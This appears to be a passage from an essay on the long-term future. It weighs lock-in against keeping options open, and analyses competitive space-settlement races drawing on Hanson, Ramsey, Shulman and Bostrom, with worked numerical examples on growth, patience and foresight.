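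without the government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
with the government: 1 × 95 = 95.

Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would choose the government and make the future worse. The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on the 5 per cent loss, which nobody could measure. If the loss were half a per cent, the government would be the better choice.

Waiting can be worthwhile even for people who have a fairly good idea of what to do. Suppose we have a 0.6 chance of picking the better of two constitutions, and people a century from now would have a 0.9 chance. We should let them decide if they will get the opportunity. But if there is a 0.4 chance that somebody else imposes the worse constitution in the meantime, waiting gives us only a 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 chance of getting the better one, so we should choose now. Anyone who fears that others will impose a worse choice first has a reason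 to act early.

Expiry dates can also end good rules. A rule that comes up for renewal every 20 years does so 50,000 times in a million years. If each vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to renew a good rule, the rule has practically no chance of lasting that long. A bad rule wouldn't last either, which is the purpose of expiry dates. But a generation that wants its successors to be free to undo its work can't also expect that work to shape the far future.

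### Which acts keep options open

DiGiovanni's argument about unawareness also applies to this strategy. To justify the strategy, we would need reason to think that more options lead to better futures, and that a particular act leaves more options open once we account for effects nobody has thought of.

The second is hard to judge even if we consider only the effects people have thought of. According to Forethought, one way to slow AI development is to help a single country get far enough ahead that it can pause at the critical moment without being overtaken. MacAskill admits that this creates a strong risk of one extremely powerful entity, which could close off everyone else's options. He therefore prefers a lead shared by several companies or a coalition of democracies. He also warns that many of his proposals may turn out to be misguided or even harmful. An agreement to slow down could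 fail because rivals ignore it.

However, some acts close off options more obviously than others. Giving one person permanent control of every army would leave the rest of humanity with fewer choices by almost any reckoning, and a constitution with an amendment procedure leaves more choices than the same constitution without one. We can know this without forecasting a million years ahead. It gives us reason to be suspicious of some acts, though it doesn't prove that the total effects of preventing a dictatorship are good, which is what DiGiovanni asks for.

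Successors also have to choose well. One argument for trusting very rich successors is that people's appetite for comforts levels off, whereas their wish to do good may not. Somebody with enormous wealth might therefore spend nearly all of it on doing good, even if that wish is weak. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that some selfish wants never level off, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect things such as stamps. People may also spend their fortunes on what they wrongly believe to be good, such as building endless temples to a favourite god. A dictator might even refuse to find out what is good, in case it changed his mind.

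Better information therefore helps only if the people who have it also care about using it well. Some of the same doubts arose about survival. If we can't tell whether humanity's survival will be good, we can hardly be sure that it will be good to give the survivors more power to shape the world.

Keeping options open may also require someone strong enough to stop others from closing them. A ban on permanent constitutions would need enforcing, perhaps by the same machines that could enforce such a constitution. MacAskill himself points out that a world that began by agreeing on a few minimal moral norms could go on to a much more thorough lock-in. And if every generation leaves the decision to the next, nobody ever makes it, and the world keeps changing in ways nobody chose.

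## Settling space among rivals: what competition does to foresight

A ruler who wants to keep a civilisation on course has to be able to reach everyone in it. A radio message crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, but an order to a colony a thousand light years away would take a thousand years to arrive, and the reply would take another thousand. If settlers leave for the stars before agreeing on any rules, they may compete for a very long time with nobody able to stop them. Assadi gives this as one of his hypothetical examples of an evolutionary future. Settlers who want resources for anything besides making more settlers would gradually lose ground to those who don't.

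### The race to the next star

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out how such a race might go. He imagines settlers sending out small craft, which he calls seeds. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds, most of which perish on the way. He assumes that nobody can travel faster than light and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first gets them. He also assumes that colonies want different things, are free to act on what they want, and race for long enough that the fastest come to make up the leading edge.

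Let N be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive. Each colony then has N ÷ A successors on average. If that number is above 1, a colony can launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and pull ahead without its line dying out. Colonies at the leading edge will keep doing this until

N ÷ A = 1,

when only one seed from each colony survives to found another. Here is an example with invented numbers. Every seed flies 50 light years at half the speed of light, which takes a century, and one in a thousand survives.

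| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Survivors | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.20 |

The line that launches after 80 years is the fastest, but it halves in every generation and soon dies out. The line that waits 150 years has the most offspring. But after 10,000 years it is 500 light years behind the line that waits 100 years, and it finds the best stars taken.

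Settlers in this race would put a great deal more resources into each seed to improve its chance of survival. If every light year is equally dangerous, halving the danger raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million, which would justify using up to a million times as many resources per seed. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson adds that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

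He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers use up whatever supports fast growth and move on. If those left behind still want what their ancestors wanted, they hurry after the others instead of building anything lasting.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what people might lose in such a race. Humour, music, games and friendship take time and energy. They may have helped our ancestors survive and find mates, but they might not help anyone in a future economy, and those who give them up could grow faster than those who don't. Bostrom later suggested that digital minds might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. In his interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi gave the example of a mind that doesn't need to experience anything to file lawsuits.

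Nobody has seen such a race. Hanson points out that his model fits what astronomers see nearby. A survey of 230 Sun-like stars found nothing around them blocking as much as one per cent of their light. This is what one might expect if settlers had passed through in a hurry, but we would see the same if nobody had ever been there. The model also predicts a "wall" of new settlement somewhere in the distance, and seeing one would be much better evidence.

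Hanson says the most serious gap in his analysis may be that it leaves out slower settlers with different values, who could follow the first wave and use what it left. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would still cover about half the volume, since 0.79³ ≈ 0.49. So the winners may not get everything, even if the race goes as he describes.

### How far a small advantage goes

A tiny difference in growth is enough to crowd somebody out, given time. Suppose that two groups start out equal and one grows faster by 0.01 percentage points a year. After t years, the ratio of their sizes is

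e^(0.0001 × t).

| Years | Faster group's size ÷ slower group's size | Slower group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 100,000 | about 22,000 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | practically none |

Nobody would notice such a difference within a lifetime. Even if the slower group began with 99.9 per cent of everything, it would have only about 4 per cent after 100,000 years.

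The advantage also has to stay the same throughout. Assadi argues that technology now changes too fast for that, because a practice that helps under one technology may be useless under the next. This may be why countries keep so many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than coal. If technology eventually stops changing, small advantages will have time to add up.

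The larger problem with the table is that both groups have to keep growing exponentially. As *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes, settlers can't do that, because each of them takes up space. At a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time, so its yearly rate of growth is

3 ÷ t.

After 10,000 years that is 0.03 per cent, and after 30,000 years, 0.01 per cent. From then on, the total settled space grows more slowly than the gap between the two groups is supposed to widen, so the faster group can't keep gaining at that rate for long unless the other one shrinks. The factor of 22,000, though a fair estimate for two groups with room to grow, is therefore a poor one for two groups spreading through the galaxy for 100,000 years.

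A small difference in speed can still decide who gets each star, because the first group to land takes it. If one group's craft are 0.01 per cent slower than its rivals', they will be 10 light years behind after 100,000 light years. That is more than twice the distance from the Sun to the nearest star, and somebody else may already own every star they reach.

How strongly this shapes the settlers also depends on how they travel. Crossing 100,000 light years in hops of 50 takes 2,000 generations, and each may differ a little from the last. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with a plan to launch long-range craft that settle distant places directly. That plan takes few generations, so competition within the species might lead to different strategies.

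The pressure for speed may also vary from place to place. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Wei Dai asked whether it would apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

### Whether the patient inherit everything

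There is an older argument that competition favours people who care about the future. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, suggested in 1928 that if some families are more patient than others, the most patient will end up owning all the capital. Suppose one family will save for any return above 2 per cent a year, and another only for a return above 4 per cent. If capital earns 3 per cent, the first family saves and the second spends what it has. As capital accumulates, the return falls towards 2 per cent, and the second family ends up owning nothing. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this for families that can't borrow against their future wages.

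Hanson extends the idea to nations, religions and firms. *Long Views Are Coming* notes that animals plan for the length of a chase and farmers for a year, while modern organisations can make modest plans over a few years. He expects competition to keep selecting for longer views until actors who care about the distant future, and can plan for it, dominate the world. He calls this a "race to the top", since each nation or firm gains by learning to plan further ahead, without needing anyone else's agreement.

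His settlement model contains a stranger version of the same idea. Once the wave of settlement reaches a steady pattern, colonists have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. They value a payoff in ten thousand years as much as one tomorrow, provided it arrives at the same place relative to the front. Competition therefore does lead colonists to plan far ahead, but only about how to keep up with the front.

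If competition favours patience, one might ask why the patient don't own everything already. Suppose that capital earns 5 per cent a year and the world economy grows by 3. A family that reinvested all its income would increase its share of the world's wealth by a factor of

e^(0.02 × 500) ≈ 22,000

in 500 years. If it had owned a millionth of the world's wealth in 1526, it would own about 2 per cent today. No family has managed this. Wars, taxes, thieves and quarrelling heirs get in the way, so to inherit the future a family must also be able to hold on to what it has.

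In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson takes high investment returns as perhaps the strongest evidence that today's actors neglect the distant future. If they valued it more, they would save more, and returns would fall. He also cites projects that cost over a billion dollars, which usually finish late, run over budget and turn out not to be worth the money. One possible explanation is that we evolved to value the next generation half as much as ourselves, because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. Over a generation of 27 years, that comes to a discount of about 2.6 per cent a year. A commenter replied that ageing explains impatience better, since people have little reason to save for their old age. Hanson leans towards the view that cultures haven't yet found good general methods of planning ahead, although religions have long invested in winning converts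 and teaching the young.

Hanson openly acknowledges how bad long-term plans are. Someone whose five-year plan fails may lose their career over it, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan can have a long career before anyone finds out whether it failed. He would like to try prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, but admits that there is little experience with long-term ones.

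Even if Hanson is right about where this leads, the actors who eventually take the long view may not want what people want now. He says this gives him pause, but he fears that if ordinary people stay in control, they will keep neglecting the future. By Assadi's standard, though, a future chosen by the winners of a long competition is still an evolutionary one for us, because competition has already changed what they value.

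### Compete first, choose later

Perhaps nobody has to change their values to compete. Assadi traces this argument to a 2012 version by Carl Shulman, who co-wrote "AGI and Lock-in". Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, elaborated it the following year. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the stars with happy people and its neighbour wants only to expand. The first can also expand as fast as possible, then start creating happy people when nothing is left to claim. It only has to carry the extra instructions on its craft.

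Shulman thought those instructions would add almost no weight. The craft would already carry engines, factories, an AI system and enormous stores of data. If the extra load slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years. Differences in the distance between stars would matter far more. The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end before such a small delay could grow large enough to decide it.

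This plan also needs very little foresight. The founders have to know that stars will be useful for whatever they want later, but they don't need to know what the universe will be like in a billion years, or even exactly what a good society is.

Assadi cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, for a more sceptical view, in an essay that asks whether evolution will select for or against altruism. It is easy to see where the plan could go wrong. The instructions have to survive every copying. If each generation has a 0.001 chance of losing them for good, only

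0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

of the lines still have them after 2,000 generations. Error-checked digital copies could do far better than this. At a one-in-a-million chance, 99.8 per cent of the lines keep their instructions.

It may be harder to know when to stop. A colony that starts spending its resources on happiness has fewer left for defence, and a neighbour that never wanted anything but expansion may be waiting for that moment. If each colony waits for the others to stop first, all of them may burn their stars to keep up. The civilisation must also have decided in advance to give up present comfort for people billions of years away, which few people today would do. Hanson accepted that patient settlers could win this way, but said they would need a lot of foresight and self-control.

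### Patience without knowledge

Competition can certainly favour people who know more. Suppose that two funds bet all their money every year on whether the harvest will be good or bad, and that a correct bet doubles the money placed on it. Six harvests in ten are good. One fund knows this and puts 60 per cent of its money on a good harvest and 40 per cent on a bad one. The other thinks the two are equally likely and divides its money evenly, so it never gains or loses. The first fund multiplies its money by 1.2 in a good year and by 0.8 in a bad one. After 500 years, with 300 good harvests, it has

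1.2³⁰⁰ × 0.8²⁰⁰ ≈ 24,000

times as much as it started with. But if the funds bet only once, on something that can happen only once, the better-informed fund has a 0.4 chance of ending up poorer than its rival. Luck and knowledge look the same after a single bet.

The long-run effects of an action are mostly like the single bet. At any time, the winners are those whose habits have worked so far, and a consequence that hasn't happened yet can't have helped anyone win. A family may become rich by saving for the year 3000 without knowing what its wealth will do to the world in the year 10,000.

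Competition can even remove people who are right. Suppose that a disaster strikes about every 100,000 years and that preparing for it slows growth by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the prepared and unprepared started out equal in number and growth could last that long, the unprepared would outnumber the prepared by 22,000 to 1 when the disaster came. If it then killed 99.9 per cent of the unprepared and none of the prepared, the unprepared would still outnumber them by 22 to 1. If it struck every 10,000 years instead, the prepared would win easily, because the unprepared would outnumber them by only 2.7 to 1 beforehand.

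Competition may well select for patience, and for good judgment about things that recur many times while the competitors are watching. The main weakness in Hanson's hope for long views is that he would have to show separately that competition also produces knowledge of things that happen rarely or have never happened. Actors with a long view might pay for research into such things, which would improve on today. But the research would face the same difficulties, and competition would not reveal whose conclusions were correct until it was too late to use them.

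### The price of stopping to think

A civilisation with rivals also has more to lose by taking time to learn. One with no rivals could put off settling space for a thousand years while it worked out what to do. If it then spread at a constant speed for ten billion years, it would lose about three ten-millionths of the volume it could otherwise have reached. With a rival nearby, it could lose nearly everything by the same delay, because the rival would have a thousand years' start.

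That time could be very useful. Milan Ćirković argues in *Forecast for the Next Eon* that a civilisation's best long-run policy depends on cosmology, which may remain incomplete for a long time. For example, very large irregularities in the universe could come into view only much later. A civilisation that commits early may therefore be following the wrong plan.

Some kinds of waiting help a civilisation even when it has rivals. In Hanson's model, settlers should stay in a colony until its growth begins to slow, since a colony that is still growing quickly can launch far more seeds a little later. For the same reason, a civilisation in a race can take time for research that makes its ships faster, but it has much less time to study whether the race is worth winning.

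Foresight alone wouldn't let anyone leave the race either. The settlers in Hanson's model know their technology, anticipate what the other colonies will do and choose the best reply. They still burn through the common resources, because a colony that refuses falls behind, as a band of foragers that refused to farm would have done. Someone who foresees all this still can't prevent it without an agreement.

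The knowledge would be much more useful before the first ships leave, while everyone can still talk to everyone else. According to Hanson (2008), what our descendants do in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era". He doesn't think such coordination comes naturally, since genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but hardly at all on larger scales. Once colonies are a thousand light years apart, each round of negotiation takes two thousand years, and nobody can quickly check whether the others keep their promises.

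### Easier to predict, and less to choose

Strong competition can make the far future easier to predict. Hanson says uncoordinated competition lets biologists explain how creatures behave using hard limits and selection. In the same way, he could say something about settlers in a billion years without knowing their language, politics or religion, because those who behaved differently would no longer be at the front of the expansion. Song Jian could say far less about Chinese parents forty years ahead.

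If the fastest spreaders will end up with most of the stars whatever we do, that forecast is as useless to anyone who wants to make a difference as Tarsney's forecast of the number of stars.

*Long Views Are Competitive* also argues that the further ahead people look, the more they should attend to competition and the less to debating what they want. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours doesn't need to eat or work and can spend the day on art and love, but someone who cares about the next ten years has to earn a living. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive this year, but not several decades. Hanson suggests allying with a group that has a good chance of winning.

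A commenter on the post drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If a highly competitive world ends up in the same state whatever we do, our actions matter only if competition is weak, so we should plan for that case. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance of strong competition, in which our efforts change nothing, and a 0.2 chance of weak competition, in which they raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1. The overall gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and all of it comes from the weak case. This seems the better advice for someone who wants to choose the future, provided they can't affect how strong the competition will be. If they can, by helping to reach an agreement before anyone leaves, doing so may matter more than either plan.

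Competition also leaves some details open. Biologists can predict that any animal living on the deep sea floor will withstand enormous pressure, but nobody could have deduced the anglerfish from that. Settlers might keep any art or customs that put them at no disadvantage in the race. The smaller the disadvantage that can lose the race, the less is left to choose, and over 100,000 light years even a 0.01 per cent difference in speed may be too much.

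### A place that nobody can take

If settlers needed few resources to defend a star against any attacker, they could stop competing once they had it. Distance helps the defenders, since an attacker has to bring weapons across light years while the defenders can draw on a whole star. But an attacker might need only one fast, heavy object that the defenders fail to see in time. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence or attack, and there has been no interstellar war to learn from.

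The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually provide some protection from rivals. Ćirković explains that it creates horizons no signal can ever cross, and Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. But rivals will have had all that time to compete over who lives in each group. The Milky Way and Andromeda will also stay in the same group, so rivals within it will still be able to reach each other.

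A strong defence doesn't prevent the race. Hanson's model assumes that the first seed to land keeps its star, and it ignores the cost of defending it, yet the settlers still burn the commons. Safe possession may even make the race fiercer, since a star that nobody can take is worth more to whoever gets there first. Defence helps only if the settlers who hold the stars at the end still want something besides more stars, so it works best with Shulman's plan, which preserves the settlers' original values during the race.

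Defence also protects whatever the owners choose to do. A group that can ignore its rivals can, as the Andaman islanders did, keep a gentle way of life that would otherwise have died out, or it can torment its own members for a billion years with nobody able to intervene. Assadi asks whether competition lets anyone choose at all, and strong defence is a reason to think it does. But in a galaxy of a million impregnable societies, each would control only its own future, and nobody could choose how the galaxy as a whole turned out.

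A civilisation that ends competition among its own members may still face it from other civilisations. In a footnote, Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the same problem will return whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Assadi says this is important but leaves it aside to keep his paper short. A world government that has kept the peace for ten million years has no authority over strangers, who may be the winners of the kind of race it prevented at home.

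What happens then depends largely on whether defence is easier than attack. If it is, the two civilisations will meet at a border and each can keep what it has. If attack is easier, the one that prepared better for war will probably win, and the other's choices about its future will hold only until it loses. They could also agree on a treaty, but they would have to negotiate it without a shared history or a government above them.

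We don't know whether such a meeting will ever happen, because estimates of how often intelligent life arises differ enormously. If intelligent life is rare enough, the expansion of the universe will separate civilisations before they can find each other. But a civilisation that can't rule out neighbours has some reason to expand quickly and arm itself, and might do so even if it is alone.
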